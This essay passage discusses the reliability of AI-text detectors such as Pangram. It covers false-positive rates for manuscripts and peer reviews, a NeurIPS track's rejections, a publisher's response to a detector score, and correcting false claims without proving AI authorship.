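A single detector flag is not enough evidence to punish a writer, especially where the rules permit some AI use. Suppose a publisher allows AI polishing, and 10 of its 1,000 manuscripts are AI-written and 300 are AI-polished. At the rates Pangram showed on peer reviews, it would correctly flag 9.7 manuscripts on average and wrongly flag 9.3. Nearly half of the accused authors would have followed the rules. The NeurIPS conference had over 75,000 reviews in 2025, so even a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean about 75 wrongful accusations.

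Longer texts allow a stricter standard. In 2026, one track of NeurIPS rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of its submissions, after Pangram flagged a large share of their passages. If a polished paper has 20 passages and each has a 3.1% chance of a false flag, the chance that at least half are flagged is less than one in a billion. This calculation assumes the errors are independent, but Saha and colleagues warn that they may not be, because an author's style runs through the whole paper. The conference sensibly also considered authors' declarations of AI use and patterns in their submissions.

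Simon & Schuster took the opposite approach after a researcher ran its bestseller *Daggermouth* through Pangram. The publisher said that nobody should draw conclusions about an author's work from tools that produce false positives. The author denies using AI. The publisher is right not to treat a score as proof, but people don't usually ignore witnesses or editors completely just because they sometimes make mistakes.

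Often nobody needs to prove that a model was involved. The New York Times found invented quotations in Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, and they would be just as false if he had made them up himself. If the bus company says that the 11.40 carries 31 passengers a night and Ruth's page gives the number as sixty, the news site can correct the figure and ask her where she got it. It can refuse her next piece if she has no answer, without finding out who wrote the sentence.
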